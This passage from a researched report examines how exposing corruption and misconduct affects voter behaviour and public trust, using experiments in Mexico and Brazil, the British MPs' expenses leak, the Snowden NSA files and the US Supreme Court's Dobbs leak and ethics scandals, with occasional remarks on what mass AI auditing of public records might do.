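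The large fall in the bottom row comes from only two municipalities, Tonalá and Tlajomulco de Zúñiga, where auditors questioned 67% and 100% of the spending. Other features of those municipalities could have contributed to it. The other rows are also hard to explain as a simple disappointment effect, because news of minor corruption reduced turnout more than news of moderate corruption did.

Chong and colleagues surveyed 750 voters about ten days after the elections. Overall, the corruption flyer did not change the share of people who thought their municipal government dishonest, which was already 45% in the placebo group. In the two worst municipalities, that share rose by 36 points. However, the survey covered only 15 of the precincts that received the corruption flyer, so this increase comes from very few neighbourhoods.

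The evidence that the flyer weakened party attachment is less convincing than the evidence that it reduced turnout, which was lower than in both comparison groups. In the placebo group, 15% of people identified with the incumbent party. The figure was about 7 points lower in the corruption-flyer precincts, but it was also 5 points lower among people who received no flyer, and the difference between these two groups was not significant. The placebo flyers may have improved the incumbent party's image, or the placebo group may have been unusually loyal by chance.

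### Six trials with almost no effect

Striking results are easier to publish than dull ones, so two well-known studies may give a distorted picture. To avoid this, Dunning, Grossman and colleagues (2019), in *Voter information campaigns and political accountability*, coordinated trials in several countries and committed to an analysis before they saw any data. They completed six trials, two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico. Voters received flyers, text messages or videos about their politicians' records within two months of an election. In most of the trials, researchers had first asked voters what they expected, so they could separate good news from bad.

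Across 24,007 observations, support for incumbents rose by 0.6 points after good news and 0.4 points after bad news, but neither change was distinguishable from zero. Turnout did not change overall either. The gap between the news and a voter's expectations made no measurable difference, so the belief-updating model predicts these votes poorly, even if it describes beliefs well.

These results conflict less with the earlier studies than they appear to, because the combined trials had a good chance of detecting a change only if it affected about 5 in 100 voters' choice of candidate or 4 in 100 voters' decision to turn out. The Mexican flyers reduced turnout by 1.3 in 100. In Ferraz and Finan's data, each further violation reduced the mayor's winning margin by 3.4 points, which would require fewer than 2 in 100 voters to switch to the runner-up. A change that small can unseat a mayor in a close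 race and still go undetected in the trials. Dunning and colleagues do rule out that giving voters an audit finding typically has a large effect on their behaviour, in either direction.

### Trust after scandals in Spain

Votes are a crude measure of trust, because someone who distrusts every candidate may still choose one. Two Spanish studies measured trust directly. In early 2013, while the European Social Survey was conducting interviews in Spain, newspapers published evidence of secret payments within the governing People's Party, recorded by its former treasurer, Luis Bárcenas. In a 2017 article, Macarena Ares and Enrique Hernández compared people interviewed before and after the news, and found that the scandal lowered trust in politicians. The timing of the interviews was only roughly random, because people who are easy to reach tend to be interviewed early.

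Albert Solé-Ollé and Pilar Sorribas-Navarro studied local corruption scandals across Spanish municipalities and reported lasting harm to trust in local politicians. The scandals did not break in randomly chosen municipalities, so it is harder to be sure that they caused all of the difference in trust.

The Bárcenas result gives some support to Easton's worry that distrust spreads, since the publication of one party's accounts lowered trust in politicians as a group. Neither study tested whether people also became less willing to accept what courts and regulators decide.

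### Indignation or resignation

Exposing corruption can make people indignant enough to turn against the guilty, or so resigned that they give up on politics. Brazilian voters seem to have responded with indignation and Mexican voters with resignation. Chong and colleagues cite cross-country work by Monika Bauhr and Marcia Grimes, who found that greater transparency demobilizes voters where corruption is high. But high corruption alone cannot explain the difference between the two countries, because auditors also found corruption in at least 73% of the Brazilian municipalities that Ferraz and Finan studied.

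Local media may explain why the results differ. In Brazil, voters punished corrupt mayors and rewarded clean ones more strongly in places with a local radio station, and this pattern held after Ferraz and Finan controlled for literacy, income, population density and political competition. But radio stations were not assigned at random, so places with one may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. The weak effects in the Dunning trials fit the same explanation, because those trials informed voters privately. Someone who reads a flyer alone doesn't know whether the neighbours have read it, whereas a radio broadcast reaches everyone at once. This could explain why Brazilians acted together, but not why Mexicans who read a flyer stayed at home.

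Chong and colleagues suggest that those Mexicans saw nobody better to vote for. To test this, they looked at municipalities where the challenger had served in the state legislature, whose work only 17% of people approved of. There the corruption flyer lowered the challengers' vote by 3.6 points, compared with 0.6 points elsewhere. The explanation is plausible, but only three municipalities had such a challenger, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways, including how much corruption the flyers revealed. Challengers throughout the experiment were also at a disadvantage because the law barred parties from campaigning by the time the flyers arrived, so none could do what the challenger in Viçosa had done.

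Brazil's compulsory voting may make the contrast look sharper than it is. It gives disgusted voters a reason to turn out anyway, and Ferraz and Finan did not study turnout. However, Chong and colleagues mention another experiment, during a 2008 Brazilian election, in which publicizing a left-wing candidate's criminal record reduced turnout even though voting was compulsory.

The evidence on visible sanctions is stronger, but it concerns their effect on corruption rather than on public trust. The audit lottery shows that exposure led to more legal action and less corruption, and the behaviour of second-term mayors suggests that the legal action helped to reduce corruption. No study here tested whether seeing an official convicted keeps citizens engaged or restores their trust. A conviction might reassure people that the system works or confirm their suspicion that everyone in it is corrupt.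 Brazil's auditors sent their findings to prosecutors as well as to the press. A mass AI auditing project that only published its findings would probably lose much of the deterrent effect while still exposing voters to the bad news.

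## Two large leaks: British MPs' expenses in 2009 and the NSA files in 2013

Brazil's government chose to publish its audits. The British House of Commons and the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, tried to keep their records secret until somebody leaked them. Each leak led to new laws within about two years. Pollsters had been asking about trust in politicians and government for decades, so there are figures from before and after each leak.

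### How the expenses records came out

Most Members of Parliament (MPs) could claim an allowance for running a second home, worth £24,222 a year by April 2009. Officials asked for few receipts. Flinders and Anderson (2022), in *MPs' expenses*, trace these lax checks to decades in which prime ministers refused MPs a pay rise because they feared voters' reaction, and let MPs make up the difference through expenses.

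The Commons had published each MP's total expenses since 2004, but not the individual claims. When journalists requested the claims under the Freedom of Information Act, MPs tried to exempt themselves from the Act and fought the request in court. They lost in the High Court in 2008 and prepared to publish a version with much of the detail blacked out. Before they could, someone working for a government contractor sold the full records to the *Daily Telegraph* for £110,000, as Larcinese and Sircar recount in *Crime and punishment the British way*. The newspaper began publishing them in May 2009 and continued for weeks.

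People remember the silly expense claims. Eggers and Fisher (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and the UK Parliamentary Expenses Scandal*, list a floating duck house, the cleaning of a moat and 500 sacks of manure. Other claims were closer to fraud. Some MPs "flipped" their second home, changing which of two houses they designated as the second so that taxpayers would pay for work on both, and some claimed interest on mortgages they had already paid off. The Speaker of the House was forced to resign, the first since 1695, and courts eventually convicted six MPs.

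The press coverage an MP received did not always match the amount the MP had to repay. One Conservative frontbencher received enormous coverage for flipping, but the official review asked him to repay nothing because his claims were within the rules. The review ordered another MP to repay more than £19,000, though the *Telegraph* had not detailed that MP's claims. Both cases come from *Representative misconduct, voter perceptions and accountability* (Vivyan, Wagner and Tarlov, 2012).

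### The Guardian's readers as auditors

Parliament released its own blacked-out version of the expenses files in June 2009. The *Guardian*, which did not have the leaked files, put these pages on a website and asked readers to sort them. About 1,700 people joined in the first 90 minutes, according to *Guardian launches 'major crowdsourcing experiment' with MPs' expenses application*. Each reader saw one page, labelled it (for example, "claim" or "blank") and marked whether it was interesting. A journalist still had to find out whether anything was wrong with the pages marked interesting.

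At one point 20,810 readers had reviewed 174,421 documents, about eight each, according to GOOD's *crowdsourcing the british mp expense scandal*. That was about 25% of the material if the total was 700,000 documents, as reports of the launch said, or 38% if it was 457,153 pages, the figure in Arzheimer's *A New Approach to the Expenses Scandal*. Either way, the readers covered far more than a newsroom could have.

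*Crowdsourced document analysis and MP expenses* (Willison, 2009) describes two changes the developers made for a second batch of about 30,000 pages that December. They could steer readers towards the most valuable documents, such as the shadow cabinet's claims, and they could require several people to review a page before it counted as done. Requiring more than one reviewer can greatly reduce false positives. Suppose that nearly all of the 457,153 pages were sound and that each reader wrongly flagged 5% of sound pages. One reader per page would produce about 22,900 false positives. If two readers judged each page independently and journalists followed up only the pages that both had flagged, there would be about 1,100. Mass AI auditing could also check each page twice, but two runs of one AI model tend to make the same mistakes, so a second run would remove fewer errors than a second person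 would.

The readers could also check only what Parliament had left unredacted. The official version hid addresses, so nobody could have used it to spot an MP flipping homes. AI would have read the pages faster, but the same details would have been missing.

### How far trust fell, and for how long

Few Britons trusted politicians even before the expenses leak. The polling company Ipsos has asked Britons since 1983 whether they trust various professions to tell the truth. The share who trusted politicians was 18% in 1983 and peaked at 23% in 1999, according to Ipsos' *The public do not trust politicians*. It was 21% in November 2008, the last reading before the leak, according to Ipsos' *Only One in Five Say They Trust Journalists to Tell The Truth*. In 2009 it fell to 13%.

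In a separate poll for the BBC at the end of May 2009, Ipsos found that 62% of people thought MPs put their own interests first, up from 45% in 2006. Eighty percent blamed the parliamentary system, not just the politicians. While 76% did not trust MPs in general to tell the truth, only 44% said the same of their local MP.

The British Social Attitudes survey includes two harsher questions. *Damaged Politics?* (Curtice, Montagu and Sivathasan, 2024) gives the figures up to 2023, and *Who supports Reform?* (Curtice, 2026) gives those for 2026.

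| Year | "Almost never" trust governments to put the nation before their party | "Almost never" trust politicians to tell the truth in a tight corner |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 34% | 57% |
| 2007 | 23% | 49% |
| 2009 | 40% | 60% |
| 2010 | 33% | 56% |
| 2011 | 31% | 51% |
| 2013 | 32% | 45% |
| 2016 | 26% | 45% |
| 2023 | 45% | 58% |
| 2026 | 45% | 58% |

Distrust of governments rose by 17 points and distrust of politicians by 11 when measured from 2007, but by only 6 and 3 when measured from 2006. The survey has no reading for 2008, when the banking crisis struck, so it cannot separate anger about expenses from anger about the economy. The rise did not last. By 2013 fewer people distrusted politicians' word than in 2007, although distrust of governments was still higher than it had been that year. Some of the early recovery may reflect the 2010 election, because trust usually rises just after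 Britain votes. The record distrust of recent years came after other shocks, including the lockdown gatherings in Downing Street, so it is hard to attribute it to the expenses scandal.

*What's trust got to do with it?*, which Fox wrote for the Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament, argues that trust was already too low to collapse. In the society's survey in late 2009, 26% of people trusted politicians a great deal or a fair amount, down one point from 2004. But the share who did not trust them at all rose by six points to 25%. The scandal seems to have turned some mild sceptics into firm ones, which a single figure for trust would not show.

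The best evidence on individuals comes from Sarah Birch and Nicholas Allen, who surveyed more than 1,000 people shortly before the leak and the same people again six months later. The University of Essex's *Would you trust a politician?* (2010) reported that attitudes had changed surprisingly little. Yet The Independent reported from the same research that 28% of those who had thought most MPs trustworthy no longer did. Both findings can be true if the trusting group was small. If it made up 30% of the sample, for example, 28% of it would be only about 8% of the whole sample. The people who changed their minds were those who had expected better, as the disappointment effect would predict.

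There is little sign that the damage spread to the courts. In a 2009 European survey that Fox cites, only 17% of Britons trusted Parliament, 13 points fewer than a year earlier, but 53% trusted the legal system. The gap has widened since. Ipsos' *Veracity Index 2025* (2025) puts trust in politicians at 9% and trust in judges at 78%, the same as judges' score in November 2008. Ipsos switched from face-to-face to telephone interviews between the two polls, which could shift the figures by a few points but hardly explains a gap that size. Easton feared that distrust of one officeholder would become distrust of all, but it seems to have spread only within politics.

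### Few voters punished their own MP

At the end of May 2009, 52% of people told Ipsos they would rather vote for another party's candidate than for an MP caught up in the scandal. By March 2010 the share had fallen to 38%. Eggers and Fisher found that implicated MPs did only about 1.5 percentage points worse than other MPs at the May 2010 general election. Neither the amount an MP had claimed nor the amount the MP had to repay affected the vote.

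Vivyan and colleagues found that voters were 22 points more likely to believe their MP had overclaimed if the press or the official review had implicated that MP. But those who believed it were only about 5% less likely to vote for the MP. If that 5% is read as percentage points, multiplying the two effects (0.22 × 5) gives a loss of 1.1 points, close to what Eggers and Fisher measured. So many voters learned the facts but mostly voted on other grounds. In Britain a vote for a local MP is also a vote for a government, and many people will tolerate a dubious mortgage claim to keep the other party out of power. Eggers (2014), in *Partisanship and Electoral Accountability*, found that implicated MPs lost less support where the local contest mattered more to the parties, and that MPs in those seats were more likely to be implicated.

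Most MPs who left Parliament after the leak did so without facing the voters again. Larcinese and Sircar count 152 MPs who did not stand again, nearly 90 of whom stepped down or lost their party's backing after the leak. MPs with more press coverage of their expenses were more likely to stand down, but the amount they had wrongly claimed had no clear effect. With the same coverage, women were more likely than men to stand down. Eggers and Fisher found no link between coverage and retirement, so the link is less certain than the small loss of votes. Larcinese and Sircar also found no effect on turnout, whereas the Mexican flyer experiment did.

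Exposure removed some politicians, but it was a poor way of picking out those who deserved to go. An AI audit that ranked every claim by the money involved might do better, if newspapers followed the ranking instead of looking for odd claims like the one for a duck house.

### A new regulator for expenses

Until 2009 MPs set and policed their own allowances. Within three months of the leak, Parliament passed a law creating the Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority (IPSA), which now decides what MPs can claim, pays the claims and sets MPs' salaries. In the BBC poll, 85% of people wanted an independent body to scrutinise MPs. Flinders and Anderson point out that IPSA survived despite early predictions that it would be abolished, and that Australia set up a similar authority in 2017. They also credit the scandal with helping backbenchers win reforms that party managers would normally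 have blocked, such as secret ballots to elect the chairs of the select committees that scrutinise ministers.

There is little evidence that any of this restored trust. YouGov's *MPs expenses, again* (2012) found that the share of people who thought most MPs were honest had fallen from 34% in 2010 to 26%, even though many of the worst offenders had gone and IPSA was operating. The *Public Attitude Survey 2012*, carried out for the official Committee on Standards in Public Life, grouped people by their overall view of standards and put 82% in the broadly positive groups in 2008, 55% in 2010 and 59% in 2012. The British Social Attitudes figures look better: the share of people who distrusted politicians' word fell from 56% in 2010 to 45% in 2013. None of these surveys links a change in trust to IPSA, and many respondents had probably never heard of it.

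IPSA may even keep attention on MPs' expenses, because it regularly publishes what each MP claims. A journalist told Flinders and Anderson that opposition parties still attack sitting MPs over their claims. Fox argues more generally that freedom of information and similar reforms helped to create "a culture of suspicion rather than trust". These effects don't make IPSA a failure, because its main job was to stop abuse of expenses, which a regulator can do without making MPs more popular.

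Flinders and Anderson believe that earlier researchers underestimated the scandal. They draw on 27 interviews and on other scholars' analysis of ordinary people's diaries. After 2009, the diarists complained more angrily about politicians and often wrote of snouts in troughs. Flinders and Anderson also suggest that the scandal helped the populist UK Independence Party, whose 2010 campaign poster showed the three main party leaders above the words "Sod the Lot". This may be right, but politicians and journalists who lived through the scandal are likely to overrate its importance, and Flinders and Anderson admit that they have no counterfactual.

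### What Snowden exposed

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a huge collection of the agency's classified files. The first story, in the *Guardian*, revealed a secret court order that required part of the phone company Verizon to hand over daily records of its customers' calls. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they had said.

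The order came from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978 to approve surveillance in national security cases. It met in secret and normally heard only from the government's lawyers. Since 2006 its judges had approved the bulk collection of phone records under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government obtain records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. They accepted that nearly everyone's call records were relevant because nobody could know in advance which ones would matter. The court did not write an opinion explaining why the law allowed this until August 2013, seven years after it first approved the collection and two months after the leak.

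The congressional intelligence committees looked little better as overseers. They knew about the programme, but secrecy rules stopped their members from telling voters. In a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir." If O'Neill is right about deception, that answer should have damaged trust more than the programme did.

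The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was supposed to balance counterterrorism against privacy, according to its chairman in Medine (2014), *Statement of David Medine*. It had no chairman until a few weeks before the leak. Once it could investigate in public, it concluded in January 2014 that the phone programme "lacks a viable legal foundation" and had "shown only limited value", according to IAPP's *pclob nsa phone program is illegal*. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. Two of its five members voted against the recommendation to end bulk collection, so even people with access to the secret evidence disagreed about what to do. Courthouse News puts the report at 238 pages, and few members of the public are likely to have read it.

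### The court ruling and the USA Freedom Act

The leak also made it possible to sue. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had thrown out a challenge to another surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their communications. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was a customer of the Verizon company named in the leaked order, so it could show that the NSA had its records. In May 2015, the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, held in *ACLU v. Clapper* that Section 215 had never authorised bulk collection. The judges reasoned that if every record was relevant, the statute's relevance requirement placed no limit on the government. They did not decide whether the programme violated the Constitution, and they did not order it to stop immediately, because Section 215 was about to expire and Congress was already debating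 its replacement.

Congress passed the USA Freedom Act less than a month later. It made three main changes:

- Phone companies keep the records. The government must ask for those connected to a specific search term, such as a phone number, and needs the court's approval.
- The court must keep a panel of outside lawyers and normally appoint one when a case raises a new or important legal question. It can decline if it explains why.
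- The government must review the court's significant opinions for release and publish as much of them as it can, or at least a summary.

The NSA stopped collecting phone records in bulk that November. An outside lawyer may now tell the judges in a secret hearing that the government is wrong. The hearing is still not an ordinary trial, because the court decides when to appoint the lawyer.

### What Americans thought

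In a Pew Research Center poll a few days after the leak, 56% of Americans called the tracking of phone records an acceptable way to investigate terrorism. Pew later asked instead whether people approved of the government's collection of phone and internet data. Approval fell from 50% in July 2013 to 40% in January 2014, while disapproval rose from 44% to 53%. In the July poll, 56% said the courts did not place adequate limits on what the government could collect.

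The NSA fared better in polls than its programme did. Pew found that 54% of Americans had a favourable view of the agency in October 2013 and 51% in January 2015. This looks like the difference between specific and diffuse support, though "favourable" is a loose measure, and the first poll came four months after the leak, so these figures would not show any earlier fall.

Trust in the federal government was already low in January 2013, when 26% of Americans told Pew they trusted it always or most of the time. The figure fell to 19% in October, but that poll took place during a government shutdown, which annoyed people for reasons unrelated to surveillance. It was back to 24% by February 2014 and at 19% again in late 2015, after Congress had passed the reforms. President Obama's promises of change did not reassure many people. In January 2014, half the public had heard nothing about them,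 and 73% of those who had heard something expected them to make little difference to their privacy.

### What a comparison group would have shown

Both leaks strengthened formal oversight, and it is fairly easy to trace how. MPs lost control of their own expenses because the public had seen how they used it, and the ACLU used the leaked order to get into court. Public confidence did not clearly rise in either country, but polls taken before and after cannot show what would have happened without the leak or the reforms. Trust in MPs might have been even lower without IPSA.

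Trust in British politicians fell by 7 points between November 2008 and the later Ipsos poll that put it at 14%. Over the same period, trust in doctors fell by 4 points and trust in teachers by 6, although neither profession was involved in the expenses scandal, while trust in journalists did not change. The average fall for these three professions was about 3 points, so perhaps half of the politicians' fall was part of a wider slump or a quirk of the survey. Three professions make a poor control group, and a few points is within the range of sampling error, but the comparison is a reason not to attribute the entire drop to the leak. The study of Spain's Bárcenas scandal had a better design, because its interviews took place just before and just after the news broke.

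These two cases also do not show that leaks usually lead to reform. They are famous partly because so much changed afterwards, and leaks that achieved nothing are harder to remember. Both depended on an insider willing to break the rules. Even a thorough audit of public records would not have found the order to Verizon.

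## The US Supreme Court: a leaked draft and ethics scandals

On 2 May 2022 the news website Politico published a leaked draft of a US Supreme Court ruling. The case, *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, concerned a Mississippi law that banned abortion after 15 weeks of pregnancy. The draft upheld the law and overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that had established a constitutional right to abortion. On 24 June the Court issued its final ruling, with the same result.

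Researchers had surveyed Americans about the Court in April, before the leak. They questioned the same people again after the leak and after the ruling, much as Birch and Allen had done during the British expenses scandal.

### The leak and the ruling

For *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, Clark, Paluck and colleagues first surveyed 2,133 adults. About 83% of them answered the second survey and 74% the third, for a total of 5,489 interviews. In May and June the researchers also surveyed about 5,000 new people each time, in case answering the same questions repeatedly had affected the original group.

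To measure legitimacy, they averaged the answers to five questions. Three were close to Gibson's questions about abolishing the Court, removing judges and limiting the Court's independence. The other two asked whether people could usually trust the Court to make rulings that are right for the country, and whether it gets too mixed up in politics. Those two are nearer to trust and specific support, so a fall in the average may not come entirely from diffuse support. The table gives the changes in points on a scale from 0 to 100:

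| Group | After the leak | Further change after the ruling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, same people each time | −6.5 | −4.8 | −11.3 |
| Democrats, new people in May and June | −7.9 | −3.5 | −11.4 |
| Republicans, same people each time | +3.2 | +4.6 | +7.8 |
| Republicans, new people in May and June | +3.3 | +3.8 | +7.1 |

More than two-fifths of the 11.3-point fall among Democrats came after the ruling, although a Dartmouth College press release, *After the US Supreme Court restricted abortion rights, public support for abortion increased*, attributed all of it to the leak.

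The survey cannot separate the leak from the decision it revealed, because the same news reports told people about both. Clark and colleagues argue that the decision mattered more. If people had mainly objected to the breach of secrecy, Democrats and Republicans should have moved in the same direction, but they moved in opposite ones. This is a good argument that the content mattered, but it leaves room for a smaller penalty for the leak itself. Suppose the leak cost the Court *l* points with everyone, while the draft's content gained it *c* points with Republicans and lost it *c* points with Democrats:

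Republicans: *c* − *l* = 3.2

Democrats: −*c* − *l* = −6.5

The solution is *c* = 4.85 and *l* = 1.65, so the leak would account for about a quarter of the fall among Democrats in May. In June, when there was no new leak, the two parties' shifts were almost equal and opposite, which fits the assumption. But Democrats may have felt more strongly about the draft than Republicans did, in which case the leak penalty could have been zero. The Swiss experiment with the leaked ministry documents could isolate the effect of a leak because all its participants learned the same facts.

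The change in the June figures could also be partly due to other divisive rulings the Court issued at about the same time, including one on gun restrictions the day before *Dobbs*.

Many scholars had expected the Court's legitimacy to withstand an unpopular decision, so a fall of 11 points in about two months surprised the researchers. But the leak only revealed early what the Court was going to announce anyway, not an error or misconduct, and people who liked the decision thought better of the Court. An AI audit showing that judges favoured one political side might divide the public in the same way, raising the court's standing with the side that benefited. Average trust could then stay fairly steady while half the country stopped accepting the court's decisions.

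### Did the damage last?

Gibson compared surveys from before and after *Dobbs*, using his three questions about diffuse support. The share of respondents who gave no supportive answer to any of them was 31.5% in July 2020, 25.5% in March 2021, 45.0% in July 2022 (just after the ruling) and 40.7% in February 2023. The small drop between the last two surveys could be chance, but the rise from 2020 to 2023 is too large for that. Each survey questioned different people, so the figures do not show whether individuals stayed hostile.

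By 2023, however, people's opinion of *Dobbs* had become a poor predictor of their support for the Court. In 2022, approval of the ruling was much more strongly associated with support among people who knew a lot about it than among those who knew little. The coefficient for this difference fell from 0.43 to 0.15 in 2023, and it was no longer significant once Gibson controlled for party, ideology and personal background. His running-tally account predicts this decline, which does not mean that support had recovered.

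Scholars disagree about what people update when they hear about a ruling. In the three accounts Gibson describes, people may revise their estimate of how far the Court is from their own ideology, their belief about how political it is, or their general assessment of its performance. If ideological distance is what matters, a list of clerical errors found by mass AI auditing should do almost no harm to a court's legitimacy, but if people judge general performance, every confirmed error could count against it. Davis and Hitt (2026) give the performance account some support, finding that their new measure of specific support reliably predicts how legitimate people think the Court is. However, people who already consider the Court illegitimate may also judge its work more harshly.

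Gibson also found that in 2023 the best predictor of support for the Court was belief in the rule of law, and he suggests that such values may be rebuilding the support that *Dobbs* destroyed. One survey cannot show whether support is recovering, though, and the values themselves may be weakening. *Partisan sorting, fatalism, and Supreme Court legitimacy* (2025), a study that followed the same people over time, finds that Democrats support the rule of law less than Republicans do. Perhaps Democrats answer such questions with the present Court in mind, but if their commitment really has weakened, the Court has less goodwill to help it recover.

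The same study finds that Democrats' diffuse support began to fall steeply after 2016 and reached its lowest point after *Dobbs*. It stayed well below Republicans' support for the rest of the study period. So the leak and the ruling deepened a decline that had begun several years earlier.

### When one judge misbehaves

Boston and colleagues tested the effect of personal misconduct in three survey experiments in 2020. In the first, about 1,400 people read about a Supreme Court nominee whom the Senate had confirmed some years earlier. Some read only that senators had questioned the nominee, and others that the senators had found an ethical, sexual or financial impropriety. In the second, about 1,650 people read about a federal appeals judge who meant to stay on the bench despite either a cancer diagnosis or allegations of misconduct. In the third, about 850 people read an article about a real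 Supreme Court decision. The article named the decision's author as either Justice Brett Kavanaugh, whom several women had accused of sexual misconduct before his confirmation, or Justice Neil Gorsuch, who had faced no such allegations.

Allegations lowered approval of the nominee by 24 to 46 percentage points and of the appeals judge by 24 to 29. The second result probably overstates the damage, since many readers would sympathize with a judge who has cancer. Naming Kavanaugh had no significant effect on approval of the decision.

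Diffuse support for the courts hardly changed. Six of the seven effects were not significant, and the other was a fall of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, after sexual allegations against the appeals judge. Boston and colleagues conclude that scandals hurt judges but that there is no evidence they harm the courts.

A small effect is still likely. All six estimates for the nominee and the appeals judge were negative, averaging about −0.03. Several of the comparisons share a control group, so their errors tend to run in the same direction, which makes the six estimates weaker evidence than six separate studies would be. The Kavanaugh experiment could not have detected much, because Kavanaugh sat on the Court in both versions and any lasting damage from his confirmation would have affected both groups' answers.

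Later work gives more reason to think misconduct can raise doubts about a judge's rulings. Baker and Canelo (2024), in *Judges Behaving Badly*, showed 2,536 people a profile of a fictional judge who was in line for a state's high court. In one version he had used his position to get out of a traffic ticket, and in another he had "liked" a social media post that partly blamed women for being sexually harassed. On a six-point scale, readers of the second version were 1.89 points more inclined to see him as a threat to women's rights and about 0.7 points more inclined to see him as a threat to the rights of racial and ethnic minorities, whom the post had not mentioned. They also expected him to rule less fairly on these groups' rights.

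The kind of misconduct mattered a lot. Although causing a car accident while drunk is a crime, it made the judge seem no more of a threat than avoiding the ticket did. This fits Tyler's emphasis on neutral decision-making.

Baker and Canelo describe a 2023 study by Alex Badas and Billy Justus, in which people who believed that more of the justices were millionaires were more likely to call the Supreme Court illegitimate and biased towards the rich. The distrust may have come first, since people who already dislike the Court may guess that its members are rich. Gibson had earlier found that campaign donations to candidates for state judgeships can damage the legitimacy of state courts, because the public sees a conflict of interest.

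Boston and colleagues mention a comparable case from Congress. In the early 1990s, many members of the House of Representatives turned out to have overdrawn their accounts at the House's own bank. People who had heard about the scandal and whose own representative was involved gave Congress as a whole lower ratings. When many members are involved, people cannot so easily blame the problem on one bad individual. Statistical analysis of every judge's rulings would tend to produce findings that implicate many judges in the same way.

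### From one scandal to many

Like the transparency experiments, the experiments on judges test only one piece of news at a time. Participants also know they are in a study and may never have heard of the judge. An AI auditing project could publish true findings about real judges every week for years, and the news media and the judges' opponents would repeat the worst of them.

A simple model shows why this could matter even if each finding does little harm. Suppose that every revelation lowers diffuse support by *d*, and that a share *r* of the accumulated loss remains when the next one arrives. After many revelations, the total loss approaches:

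*d* / (1 − *r*)

With *d* = 0.03, the average in the experiments by Boston and colleagues, the results depend heavily on how much people forget:

- If people forget everything between revelations (*r* = 0), the loss never exceeds 0.03.
- If half the loss remains each time (*r* = 0.5), it approaches 0.06.
- If 90% remains (*r* = 0.9), it approaches 0.30, more than twice the fall among Democrats over *Dobbs*.

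More frequent revelations give people less time to forget each one, which raises *r*. None of these experiments measured *r*, and *d* might not stay constant. People could get used to scandals and stop reacting, or decide after the tenth that the whole judiciary is corrupt and react more strongly.

The nearest real example began in April 2023, when journalists reported that Justice Clarence Thomas had accepted luxury travel from a wealthy Republican donor without disclosing it. Similar reports about Thomas and another justice, Samuel Alito, followed over the next few months. In Pew Research Center surveys cited in *Favorable views of Supreme Court remain near historic low* (Van Green, 2026), 48% of Americans viewed the Court favourably just before the first report, 44% that July and 47% a year later. The Court had also ruled against race-conscious university admissions shortly before the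 July survey, so even this small, temporary fall may have had another cause. Opinion of the Court was already low, and the people most likely to care about the gifts may have lost confidence in it after *Dobbs*. But a few months of true, well-publicized revelations do not seem to have caused another collapse.

### Confidence in the Court in 2026

In July 2026, 33% of Americans told Gallup that they approved of the way the Supreme Court was doing its job, the lowest figure in the 26 years that Gallup has asked the question (Jones, 2026, *Supreme Court Job Approval Slumps to Record Low*). Approval was 34% in September (Chalfant, 2026, *Supreme Court faces sour American public, poll finds*). Gallup also found that trust in the federal judiciary as a whole was at or near a record low (Jones, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Begins Term With Historically Low Ratings*).

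Other pollsters find more support. Marquette Law School (2026), which surveys Americans about the Court every few months, put approval at 47% in July. The figure had fallen to 43% by September, according to Conway (2026), in *Marquette Law School Poll finds approval of United States Supreme Court declines*. Some of the gap between Marquette and Gallup may come from the way they treat undecided people, because Marquette's approval and disapproval figures add up to 100%. Pew asks whether people have a favourable view of the Court, which is a different question again. The longer trends are similar:

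| Pollster | 2020 | Early 2022, before the leak | Summer 2022, after *Dobbs* | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marquette (approve) | 66% | mid-50s | 38% | 47% |
| Pew (favourable) | 70% | 54% | 48% | 45% |

The Court's rating in Pew's polls fell 25 points between August 2020 and July 2026, and 16 of those points had already been lost by January 2022. In the earlier Marquette Law School surveys, approval dropped much more after *Dobbs* but later recovered some of the loss. Neither series suggests that the leak alone explains the Court's present standing.

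Approval of the Court differs greatly by party. In Marquette's September poll, 71% of Republicans approved of the Court, against 36% of independents and 19% of Democrats. The recent decline has come mostly from Republicans, as the constitutional lawyer Ilya Shapiro points out in City Journal's *Don’t Judge the Supreme Court by Its Polls* (2026). In Gallup's polls, Republican approval fell from 79% in September 2025 to 58% in July 2026. The Court ruled against President Trump on tariffs and on birthright citizenship during that period, but Democratic approval stayed at 12%. The parties can evidently lose faith in the Court at different times, and a decision that lowers its support in one party may not raise it much in the other.

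### Popular rulings from an unpopular court

Shapiro argues that the low ratings reflect polarization and a general loss of faith in institutions, not a crisis of legitimacy. In a separate Gallup survey, 27% of Americans had confidence in the Court, the average for 14 major institutions and three times the figure for Congress. He also points out that people like many of the Court's decisions.

Marquette's July survey supports him on that. Majorities favoured 11 of the 13 rulings it covered from the term that had just ended. Support was 81% for limiting police access to phone location data and 66% for striking down the tariffs. Narrow majorities opposed the other two rulings, one allowing presidents to remove the heads of independent agencies and one letting political parties coordinate spending with their candidates.

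The result depends partly on which rulings a pollster includes and how it describes them. FiftyPlusOne's *Major Supreme Court decisions this term are underwater with Americans* (2026), a polling roundup from the same month, reached the opposite conclusion.

Some people may accept a ruling after the Court has made it, but Marquette Law School's surveys are weak evidence of this. In May, before the two unpopular decisions, only 27% of people thought presidents had the power to remove the heads of independent agencies, and 26% thought the limits on party spending violated free speech. In July, 49% and 47% favoured the rulings that took those positions. If the rulings had changed people's minds, the Court's authority would be stronger than its approval rating suggests. But the questions were worded quite differently in the two surveys, and a rise of more than 20 points is far too large to credit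 to the Court without better evidence. After the *Dobbs* leak, support for overturning *Roe* rose by only 3 points in the panel that Clark and colleagues followed.

Many people had also not heard of the rulings, and few people often follow the decisions that matter most to regulators. In July, 40% said they had heard a lot about the birthright citizenship decision, but only 20% said the same about the decision on independent agencies, and 37% had heard nothing about it.

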